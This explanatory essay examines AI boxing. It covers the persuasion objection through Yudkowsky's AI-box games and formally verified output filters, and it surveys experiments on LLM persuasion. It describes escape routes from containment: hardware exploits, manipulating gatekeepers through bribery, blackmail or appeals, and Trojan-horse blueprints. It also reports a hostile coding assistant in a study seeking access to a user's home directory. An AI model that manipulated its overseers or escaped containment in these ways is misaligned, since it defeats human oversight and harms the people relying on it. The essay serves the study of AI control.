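# Can an AI talk its way past a proof checker? The persuasion objection to AI boxing and formally verified output filters

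## Boxes, human gatekeepers and proof checkers

AI boxing is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of an AI system that its builders do not trust. The builders run the system in a box, an arrangement that lets it affect the world only through chosen outputs. The box may be a computer in a sealed room with no network connection, or it may consist mostly of rules about what goes in and comes out. Most writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

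The best-known objection to boxing an AI is that somebody has to read its outputs, and an AI much cleverer than its reader might persuade that reader to release it. Since about 2010, several researchers have proposed replacing the reader's judgement with a program that lets an output through only when a mathematical proof shows that the output meets a written requirement.

### Why anyone would box an AI

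In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats boxing as one answer to what he calls the control problem. John Danaher, in a series of posts on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains the problem with the example of a house purchase. A buyer with no time to view houses hires an agent, who knows things the buyer doesn't and mainly wants the fee. Companies have ways to manage this problem among humans, such as paying managers in shares, but nobody knows how to make them work on an agent far more intelligent than its employer. Bostrom therefore considers two kinds of remedy, which are shaping the AI's goals and limiting what it can do. Boxing is the second kind, and it is attractive because it might work even if the builders have got the AI's goals wrong.

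An AI acts through some device, such as a robot arm or a screen that displays text. Physical containment removes devices like the robot arm. Informational containment restricts what information flows in and out, and in the extreme case lets the AI answer only "yes" or "no" by teletype. Bostrom had no strong objection to physical containment, but he warned that it might have unforeseen weaknesses and would make the AI less useful, which some sponsors might not tolerate.

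An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, traces the name to Bostrom, but the idea is older. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his nanotechnology work, suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could study their results and use them safely. On this view, people might still safely get a proof or a drug design from a dangerous machine, because it can only answer questions.

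In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) rejected Drexler's suggestion. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge thought that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. This is an analogy, not evidence, and it covers only a mind that is faster than a human one. Vinge supposed that a qualitatively better mind would be even harder to confine.

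Work on the idea continued despite the criticism. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would first confine AI systems to simulated worlds and study them there. Two years later *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examined oracles at length. According to LessWrong, the paper sketched a design for an oracle and considered how to measure its accuracy, which questions would be safe to ask, and how the oracle might manipulate the people around it. By then few people who wrote about oracles thought that physical isolation would be enough. An oracle is useful only if its answers can affect people, so the answers had become the difficulty.

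### Three ways out

A boxed AI could escape, or do damage from inside the box, in three different ways. People arguing about boxing can easily confuse them.

An AI could escape its box by breaking the computer's security, through either ordinary software flaws or physical effects that nobody intended as outputs. For example, it could move electrons inside its processors to generate radio waves and use them to manipulate other devices. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such waves, might prevent this. Heat might also carry information out. This kind of escape doesn't require anyone to make an error of judgement, and the remedies are engineering ones.

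A boxed AI could persuade its human gatekeeper, the person who talks to it and can release it. Persuasion here includes a show of benevolence, bribery and blackmail as well as argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, presented this objection to boxing in 2002 as a short dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers. The other answers that the quality of the box doesn't matter because "Humans are not secure."

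Or the AI could supply an object that does harm once somebody uses it, such as a blueprint, a chemical or a piece of software. The object does something besides what the user wanted it for. The AI stays in its box, and its human gatekeeper never decides to release it and may remain convinced that doing so would be a mistake.

Yudkowsky's role-played games are the best-known statement of the persuasion objection, but their rules isolate persuasion of the gatekeeper and so leave out a large part of what could go wrong with a box. One person played the AI and another the human gatekeeper, and the AI player won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily chose to let the AI out. It did not count if the gatekeeper accepted a complicated blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, or allowed the AI "input-only" access to the internet that still let it send requests to other computers, although Yudkowsky granted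 that a real AI could obviously use either to escape. He also excluded the possibility that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a cellphone if security were lax. For a later variant, he suggested letting the AI win by giving a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third party to judge whether it had done so.

A single output can take both routes. Vinge's "helpful advice" works only if the captors both believe it and act on it. In a 2010 online discussion, one participant suggested asking a boxed AI for a textbook, with exercises, on how to build a safe AI, so that human researchers could do the work themselves and understand every step. Another replied that a text able to take over one reader's mind could also have that reader write a similar text for the next. Such a book is both an object to use and an attempt at persuasion, and there is no obvious way to check its instructions without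 exposing somebody to the persuasion.

### A specification, a proof and a checker

Formal verification means proving statements about programs and machines in a language exact enough for a computer to check the proof. The specification is a formal statement of the conditions an output must meet, and the proof is an argument in the same language that the output meets them. The proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects the proof, but it does not check whether the specification is the right one.

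Suppose that a program doubles whole numbers by adding each number to itself, and that somebody wants a guarantee that the result is always even. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the specification and the proof fit on one line:

`example (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩`

The part before `:=` is the specification that n + n is even for every natural number n. The part after it is the proof. Lean's mathematical library defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself, so a prover has to name that number. Here the prover names n and uses `rfl` to assert that the two sides are then the same. The checker puts n into the definition, finds n + n on both sides, and accepts the proof. If the prover had named n + 1 instead, the checker would have compared n + n with (n + 1) + (n + 1) and rejected the proof.

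Testing gives weaker assurance than proof. Running the program on every number up to a million doesn't establish what it will do with a million and one, whereas the proof covers all numbers. *Safeguarded AI* (David Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British government research programme, makes the same criticism of the usual safety tests for AI models, because they sample a finite set of questions and a user may always ask one outside it.

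The most important point for the boxing argument is that the checker works without any trust in the prover. It compares symbols according to fixed rules, so a given proof gets the same verdict whether it came from a careful mathematician or a malicious machine. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its whole case on this. It argues that a system, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", so people can validate its proofs without knowing its motives. That is right as long as the checker and its underlying logic are sound and any gaps in the proof are caught. Lean, for instance, has a command, `sorry`, that lets an author leave a gap in a proof and carry on. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether language models can repair real software and prove the repair correct, screens for that command before counting a proof as complete.

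Checking an answer is also far less work than finding one. Discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some effort, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, meaning a proof or other checkable evidence that accompanies an answer. Dalrymple wants AI systems to produce certificates for much harder questions, with a checker simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand, however large or opaque the AI is.

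The specification in the one-line example requires only that the output be even. A program that returns 0 for every input also satisfies it, and a proof checker would accept that program. If the program is meant to double its input, the specification must require doubling.

### A program in the human gatekeeper's place

A verified filter is a program that checks the proof accompanying an AI's output, and releases the output only if the proof shows that it meets the specification. The idea comes from computer security. In the late 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which software comes with a proof that it behaves as required, and the receiving computer can check the proof before running the software. Early applications were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the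 method to the hardware that runs AI, to drones and to machines that synthesise DNA.

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) had already applied a filter of this kind to a boxed superintelligence. He supposed that researchers could automatically verify that an AI is "friendly", meaning safe for humanity, but had not managed to build one. They could then ask an untrusted AI, Hal, to design it for them. Hal would run entirely under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program without revealing its data or results, even through stray signals from the hardware. An automatic test, instead of a human gatekeeper, would then decide whether Hal had produced the code of a certifiably friendly AI. If it had, the new AI would run, and only its output would be decrypted. If not, nobody would see anything Hal had written.

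The discussion under the post soon turned to persuasion. One participant asked whether anybody would trust a proof of friendliness that a hostile superintelligence had handed over. Another feared that dozens of people would have to read such a proof to verify it, "leaving opportunities for all kinds of mindhacks". Someone answered that nobody has to read it, since computers can check proofs mechanically. In a further reply, a participant said the scheme's weak point was the friendliness test, not the quarantine. That seems right, because no one had such a test then and Christiano himself thought certifying friendliness was probably incredibly difficult.

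Later proposals require less than friendliness and describe the machinery in more detail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the term "Guaranteed Safe AI" for approaches that combine a specification and a verifier with a world model, a formal description of the environment in which the AI's output will take effect. Dalrymple's programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to show that such a workflow could be practical and to build an international consensus around it. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, its present director, Nora Ammann, considers a timely consensus less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. AI still does the hard work of searching for certificates "while the checker stays small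 and trusted".

The word "gatekeeper" has changed meaning, which can easily mislead readers. Yudkowsky used it in 2002 for a person, whom he saw as the weak point of the box. In Dalrymple's 2024 usage, it means an AI-built safeguard that checks proof certificates and is the design's main strength. The newer sense is now common enough to appear in titles, as in the subtitle of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), "an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents". It is safer to call the person a "human gatekeeper" and the program a "verified filter".

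A verified filter works better against some of the three ways out than others. By itself it does not make the computer more secure, which is why Christiano needed the encryption. It defends directly against harmful objects, but only against harms that somebody has managed to write into the specification. Its effect on persuasion is harder to judge. The human gatekeeper no longer decides what comes out, so the AI gains nothing by arguing with them. But people still write the specification and the world model, and others choose the tasks, act on the outputs and can change or bypass the filter, so the AI may still have people to persuade. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit.

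If the filter really does remove the channel, the AI may have nobody left to persuade. It may still have a little influence over users, because, as Christiano pointed out, when a problem has several correct solutions the AI can choose which one to give. That influence might be small enough to measure and limit. The AI's persuasion may instead target the people who write the specification and run the system. Vinge raised a less welcome possibility in 1993, when he discussed rules built into a machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly inferior to an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind.

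## The claim that a superintelligence could talk its way out

In Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue, one speaker proposes building the box and the other objects that humans are not secure. The proponent replies that a guard can always say no, and cannot imagine any words that would change that. The other speaker answers that the AI would make the guard want to release it, because a mind that thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". This speaker then offers to test the claim in a private chat channel for at least two hours, playing the AI while the proponent plays the gatekeeper, and to pay $10 if the gatekeeper does not release the AI.

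Yudkowsky (2002) published this dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list on 6 July, and reported that he had already played the game twice. When a reader asked what such games could prove, he answered that various people planned to build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly. These people also said they couldn't imagine being convinced against their will, and he wanted to show them that they were wrong. This aim is narrower than showing that boxes never work, although some critics have judged the games as a test of boxing in general.

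### The rules

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller protocol as a guide for future players.

One person plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release the AI and is allowed to do so. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and may not turn away from the screen, consult friends or threaten to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI asks to be released. Otherwise they may resist however they like, including by being illogical, dropping out of character or refusing. The AI cannot lose before the time is up, and play may continue after that for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen.

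The AI player may lie and manipulate without the usual ethical limits, but may not use real rewards or threats. The imaginary AI can promise the human gatekeeper anything, but the person playing it can't promise to pay $100 after the game. The only real money involved is the sum the AI player pays for failing. The AI player also can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release.

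The AI player also decides how every test of the AI turns out, though the human gatekeeper is free to ignore the results. If the human gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has provided one, and within the game the cure exists. The human gatekeeper can't then declare that it killed the patients. If the human gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player describes what the inspection finds, on the assumption that such an advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts.

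The human gatekeeper settles any dispute over the rules and must announce any release. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy on the mailing list by saying that people who read a transcript would decide it wouldn't have convinced them. He argued that they would find it harder to reason themselves into feeling safe if they didn't know what had happened.

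### Who played and who won

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both men let him out. Yudkowsky recalls that the game with McFadzean lasted about four hours, which was longer than the minimum.

People then began to offer much larger sums. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three further games that Yudkowsky played for thousands of dollars, against people who seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game and lost the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

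The best-documented later games are those of Tuxedage, a LessWrong member. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he reports one win in each role. He had changed the rules so the human gatekeeper could no longer reply "k" to everything or browse other websites during play. Later that month he played the two highest bidders, who paid $300 each to play, with $750 due if he won. The winnings were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky's work. Tuxedage put his chances at 90% and 85%, while his opponents gave him 2% and less than 1%. He lost both games, one after two and a half hours and the other after five.

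In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had been certain of winning, reasoning that nobody of roughly equal ability could do anything too strange in two hours.

| Date | AI player | Human gatekeeper | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Yes |
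| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Yes |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three players, for large stakes | Once in three games |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | A LessWrong member | No |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Yes |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | No |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Yes |
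| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Yes |

The AI player won six of these twelve games, but that is not a success rate, because people have more reason to write about a surprising release than about a gatekeeper refusing for two hours. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won as human gatekeeper, had never reported it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Tuxedage told prospective human gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any exception was a statistical anomaly.

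The players were also self-selected. Many were already worried about AI, and several wanted to know what it would be like to be persuaded. SoundLogic, for example, couldn't imagine which arguments might work and saw this as a gap in his knowledge. Yudkowsky conceded from the start that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Anecdotes can still refute a sweeping claim. Russell and McFadzean had both said they couldn't imagine being talked into letting the AI out, and within hours both had done it. Their cases are some evidence that others who reason as they did could also be persuaded. They don't establish how often this would happen, or whether it would happen to a guard chosen and trained for the work. Tuxedage saw a further limit in his own games. His opponents already believed they could lose to a real superintelligence, so he wasn't sure he had changed anything.

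### The argument in four premises

The persuasion objection is easier to test when its premises stand apart:

1. A human gatekeeper reads free text that the AI has written.
2. That person can release the AI.
3. Some message, or series of messages, would make that person release it.
4. The AI can find those messages and send them in time.

An AI that wants to leave its box can talk its way out if a human gatekeeper reads its messages, the gatekeeper can release it, some message would persuade the gatekeeper to do so, and the AI can find that message. The rules of Yudkowsky's AI-box games guarantee the first two conditions, so the games provide no evidence on whether a real box would have to meet them. The games bear only on the last two conditions, and they test those with a human playing the AI.

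#### Must anyone read, and can the reader release?

The game's rules require the human gatekeeper to stay for only the first two hours, which weakens the objection that a real guard could end the conversation. McFadzean, Datawitch and Tuxedage's anonymous opponent all chose to stay for hours longer. Tuxedage says he kept his opponent talking by making statements the opponent would be unable to walk away from. Alexei had another commitment and left on time. Tuxedage thought more time might have won him that game, though he had an obvious motive to think so after losing.

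Yudkowsky later described a harder version in which the human gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has promised friends to do so immediately. The AI player gets to say one sentence first. Yudkowsky hadn't played this version, but he thought he had a decent chance of winning against someone who believed in boxing, if the stake were large enough.

Whether the person who reads the AI's messages should also be able to release it is a separate question. Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment* started a discussion of the games on a forum for a science-fiction role-playing game, where Anders Sandberg posted as Arenamontanus. He passed on a colleague's counterexample that real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, yet very few get out that way. Sandberg's explanation was that a prison is a system that can punish disloyal jailers and check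 their decisions, and convincing a system can be much harder than convincing one person. Another participant pointed out that prison therapists talk to inmates constantly without being given the keys.

In 2002, Yudkowsky had expected that some people would argue for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory around the computer. He called such proposals moot if one could show that humans can't keep the AI in. This is a good answer to proposals for a larger box, but it doesn't answer the prison example. If one person talks to the AI and a different person can release it, persuading the first is no longer enough.

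The comparison with prisons has limits too. A prisoner can't offer the guards a cure for a disease, and no prison has held an inmate much cleverer than its entire staff. Sandberg added that an AI could be effectively free without leaving its box if somebody ran its program on a computer connected to the internet or followed its innocent-looking advice. A person without a key can do either, and the AI might also try to persuade managers or outsiders who never use the terminal.

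#### Is there anything it could say?

Yudkowsky argues that people who can't think of an argument that would move them have learned very little. They have searched for one and not found it yet, which "doesn't mean they can't be convinced". Alexei came to the same view after his game. He had believed he couldn't lose because he could imagine no argument that would persuade him, and afterwards he called this a terrible way to estimate the chance of being persuaded. They are right, but this doesn't show that a persuasive message exists for everyone.

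Some human gatekeepers intend to release the AI once it convinces them that it is friendly. For them, a message that would get the AI released exists almost by definition, because a dangerous AI only has to write what a friendly one would write. A gatekeeper who has resolved never to release the AI, whatever it says, is a harder case, and the evidence from the AI-box games is thin.

The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box games had no real AI to guard. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Hal Finney (2002) asked how committed the two losing gatekeepers had been, and what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and supply reasons for keeping the AI in, so that any change of mind would be more impressive. Yudkowsky found this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it the next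 time.

Money was one way to make the human gatekeeper care, and Yudkowsky did worse when the stakes rose. The player who released him in the first of the expensive games later said he had meant not to care about the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious motive outside the game, and he remained in favour of boxing. The two losses that followed fit this explanation, although three games are too few to confirm it. A commenter on Datawitch's post offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk them into releasing the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player with more than one chance in eleven of winning would expect to profit.

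A real AI could also have advantages that the AI player in a game lacks. Datawitch lists some of these: the human gatekeeper in a game has to last only a few hours rather than a career, the AI can leave only with permission, and the person playing it isn't superintelligent. A real AI could offer real benefits too. In a game the cure for cancer is fictional, so a gatekeeper who turns it down harms nobody. I doubt anyone can be sure how these differences balance out.

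Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Many readers have suspected that the AI player simply argued that a release would publicize the dangers of AI. That argument might persuade a worried player but would be useless to a real AI. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone or breaking the spirit of the rules, and says that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way". Tuxedage let Alexei read the log of the anonymous game, and Alexei confirmed that it had taken place and that both players had kept to the rules. A commenter on Datawitch's post proposed that a trusted third party read a log and answer a few specific questions, such as whether the human gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. That would answer much of the objection without making the conversation public. Besides the rules, Datawitch had another reason for privacy, which was having said things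 in the game that they would not have said in front of an audience.

At least one winning AI player has published a transcript, in 2015, with the human gatekeeper's consent. The gatekeeper had estimated a 0% chance that he would release the AI. Playing the AI, the winner said frankly that it wanted to get out because it felt cramped, appealed to the gatekeeper's compassion, and reminded him that the decision was his. This appeal could work outside a game, but it also depended on the gatekeeper's involvement in the story.

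An AI could get out of a real box by changing its gatekeeper's mind only temporarily. SoundLogic, who let Tuxedage out, was later asked whether he still stood by that decision. He said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't, and described the episode as a phase that the AI player had induced.

#### Could the AI find it?

Tuxedage's account of his methods suggests that the right message depends heavily on the person. He wrote scripts in advance because there was no time to think during play, and he relied on surprise and on drawing the human gatekeeper into the story. He doubted that an easy, universal trigger exists, so he looked for a difficult one specific to his opponent. He blamed his loss to Alexei mainly on misreading Alexei's personality, even though the two had met before. The anonymous player had studied Tuxedage's published advice, guessed that he was working from a script,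 and deliberately threw him off it.

A superintelligence would presumably be better than Tuxedage at finding persuasive words. Finney drew that conclusion from the first two games, and it is hard to dispute for the people who lost. If a human could find the words to persuade them, a much more capable mind in the same position probably could too. The games don't provide comparable evidence about the people who held out. A boxed AI also might not be in the same position, because its builders could limit what it knows about its guard. Experiments that measure how well real AI systems persuade people provide more direct evidence about this premise than games in which a human plays the AI.

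The AI would need to succeed only once. If it had a 1% chance of success in each conversation, independently of the others, its chance of getting out at least once in a hundred conversations would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a sensible guard would shut the AI down after catching it in one. Still, a record in which human gatekeepers usually win would be little comfort, because small chances of escape add up over many conversations.

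### What the blueprint rule leaves out

Under the rules, accepting a dangerous blueprint doesn't count as a release, which limits what these results can show about a verified filter. Yudkowsky excluded this case because he wanted to test the claim that an AI can take over a mind through text, and a gatekeeper can build a dangerous machine by mistake without having their mind taken over.

In one later game, the human gatekeeper stalled by saying that the AI's suggestions were illegal or that someone else had to be consulted. After two hours and twenty minutes, the AI was still in its box, but within the game's fiction it had access to the medical databases of 500 leading US hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's mobile phones. Nanobots it had designed were also loose in the atmosphere, after the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers had checked them. The AI player accepted defeat but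 said that in real life this would be much like an escape.

Those engineers could not have found anything wrong unless one of the players chose to write that they had. Under the standard protocol the AI player makes that choice, so the rules make inspection worthless. By contrast, a proof checker's verdict depends on the proof, and the AI has no say in it. Alexei was worried enough about the protocol's rule to have it reversed, so that he, not Tuxedage, decided what was true in the imaginary world. If the AI argued that people were dying every day it stayed locked up, he could answer that in this world nobody died. He won, but Tuxedage declined to blame the rule change, and a single game couldn't show its effect.

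The games leave out harmful objects, so even if the AI player won many times, that would not show that a verified filter lets dangerous blueprints through. A human gatekeeper who never gave in might still have accepted several dangerous blueprints.

Sandberg came close to the idea of inspecting the output in another reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (July 2002). He described a role-playing version in which the AI can only exchange information. It could give people a piece of computer code and suggest that they run it, but it couldn't run the code itself or stop them from examining it for back doors, "for years, if necessary". He also ruled out fanciful attacks, such as an AI using the vibrations of its voice to fire particular neurons. But because people do the examining in Sandberg's version, they would spend those years reading what the AI had written and might still miss a back door.

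### Committees and Trojan Horse gifts

Yudkowsky listed several variants that he had no time to run himself. In one, the AI player must convince all or a majority of a committee of human gatekeepers. In another, a single player acts out the whole committee. A third gives the human gatekeeper the physical ability to free the AI but not the right. In the most elaborate, each committee member can free the AI, but they have the right to do so only together. The AI may talk secretly to any member, who may report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely.

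A committee is much harder to persuade if all its members must agree to release the AI than if any one of them can. Suppose that the AI has an even chance of persuading any one person, and that five people decide independently. The AI gets out about 3% of the time if all five must agree, but about 97% of the time if any one of them can open the box, which is worse than having a single guard. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an AI that has persuaded one member can use that person to persuade the rest. Sandberg also suggested a committee, with an audience, and considered trying it with his gaming group. He worried that it might be too easy for the AI, because his players had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

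The last variant, the "Trojan Horse gift", drops the blueprint rule and has a third party decide whether the AI player has won. Yudkowsky thought this kind of escape was better suited to role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance, than to his experiment, which could validly have shown that the AI player had no chance.

In such a game, the players never draw the blueprint or write the program, so the judge would have to decide whether it contains a trap using only their conversation about it. To test whether inspection can catch a harmful object, someone has to give the inspector a real one, such as a working program with a hidden flaw.

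## What experiments on AI persuasion show

In the AI-box games, a human always played the AI. Since 2025, researchers have had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to persuade tens of thousands of people by text, then measured what those people believed or did. None of the models is a superintelligence, but the experiments have control groups, which the games lacked, and most participants were paid survey-takers with no special interest in AI.

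### How far a conversation moves people

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led three of the biggest studies. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 British adults, who each had a conversation with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Across 707 issues, the versions of the AI moved opinion an average of 9.4 points further than in a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

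For some time it was unclear whether models were more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the earlier comparisons and found practically no overall difference. It included few studies, and the results depended heavily on the model and on how the conversation was set up.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against much stronger opponents. They held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and selected the best as opponents. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Most of the debaters later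 returned for a second round, after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best entrants from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
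| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an individual score above the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

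The fading of persuasion matters less for AI boxing than for elections, because someone who is persuaded only briefly can still release the AI. A compulsory delay between the decision and the release might help, but neither study measured opinions in the first few days, so they give little idea of how long the delay should be.

### What made the messages work

The AI's main advantage over the debaters was the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation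 in persuasiveness.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Most versions of the experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. Telling a human gatekeeper to believe only what is true is therefore a weak safeguard, whereas a proof checker is not susceptible to persuasive falsehoods.

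Training for persuasion also makes models more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of openly available models by 2.3 points on average. The effect of one small model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

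This procedure is a crude form of the search that the persuasion objection requires, since the machine tries many messages and keeps the one most likely to work. It depends on a large record of how people reacted to earlier messages. A boxed AI would have no such record unless its builders supplied one or let it talk to enough people to make its own.

Personalisation added little in most of these experiments, although Tuxedage believed that the right message depends heavily on the person. In the 2025 study it never added more than one point, whether the model had a participant's stated reasons or a fuller profile with age and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that personal details made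 GPT-4 more persuasive on political topics. A short profile also gives a model much less information than months of acquaintance with one guard would, so these results may understate how much personalisation could help a boxed AI.

The evidence is also mixed on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg's team found that a chat was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, but Argyle's team found no clear gain from interaction.

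All these methods need free text and a reader. A verified filter that released only a controller or a piece of code, with no accompanying prose, would block the flood of claims and the running conversation, and the AI would have no replies to learn from. Shortening the text is much less effective. The AI that had to write like a debater used less than a fifth as many words per message but kept about 70% of its persuasive effect.

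### From opinions to actions

To release an AI, a person has to act, and people often don't act on their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the contest with human experts, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years managed about 7 pence.

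But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Piling up facts was the best way to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still worked.

The two effects also came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. A human gatekeeper who has grown fond of the AI and is partly inclined to release it resembles the second group, and brief persuasion might be enough. A gatekeeper who opposes release would have to change their mind and then act on it. The petition results are only weak evidence that an AI could cause both changes in the same person.

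People lose almost nothing by signing a petition, but in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion where being misled lost participants money. They paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Each quiz taker had a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned a bonus whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

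When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when humans did the persuading. These figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because each question had only two answers and some people would have picked the wrong one unaided. The quiz takers also knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. People who can find out that an AI has misled them may learn to trust it less, but a human gatekeeper might never find out.

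### The distance from a shifted opinion to an open box

The political experiments measure average shifts, which don't translate into a probability of release. Suppose a guard rates "we should let this AI out" at 5 out of 100. A 13-point shift would raise the rating to 18, and the guard would still be firmly opposed. An average can also include a few people who move much further than the rest.

The participants also had no reason to hold out, since nobody had told them that the other party might be dangerous or that their job was to refuse, and they had no colleagues to consult. A real guard could have the warning, the instructions and the colleagues, and there is some evidence that specific warnings help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased. By contrast, Hackenburg's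 team cites earlier research in which simply labelling a message as AI-generated made no difference.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a more active kind of warning, in which a second model watched the conversation and privately warned the user. They asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help. One of these tasks comes closer to the guard's position than any petition does. In it, a coding assistant was setting up a simple website and, in its hostile version, tried to get access to the user's entire home directory, where private files are kept. Across the four tasks, the hostile AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without the warnings and 30.4% with them. In the file-access task, the warnings lowered its success rate by 39 percentage points.

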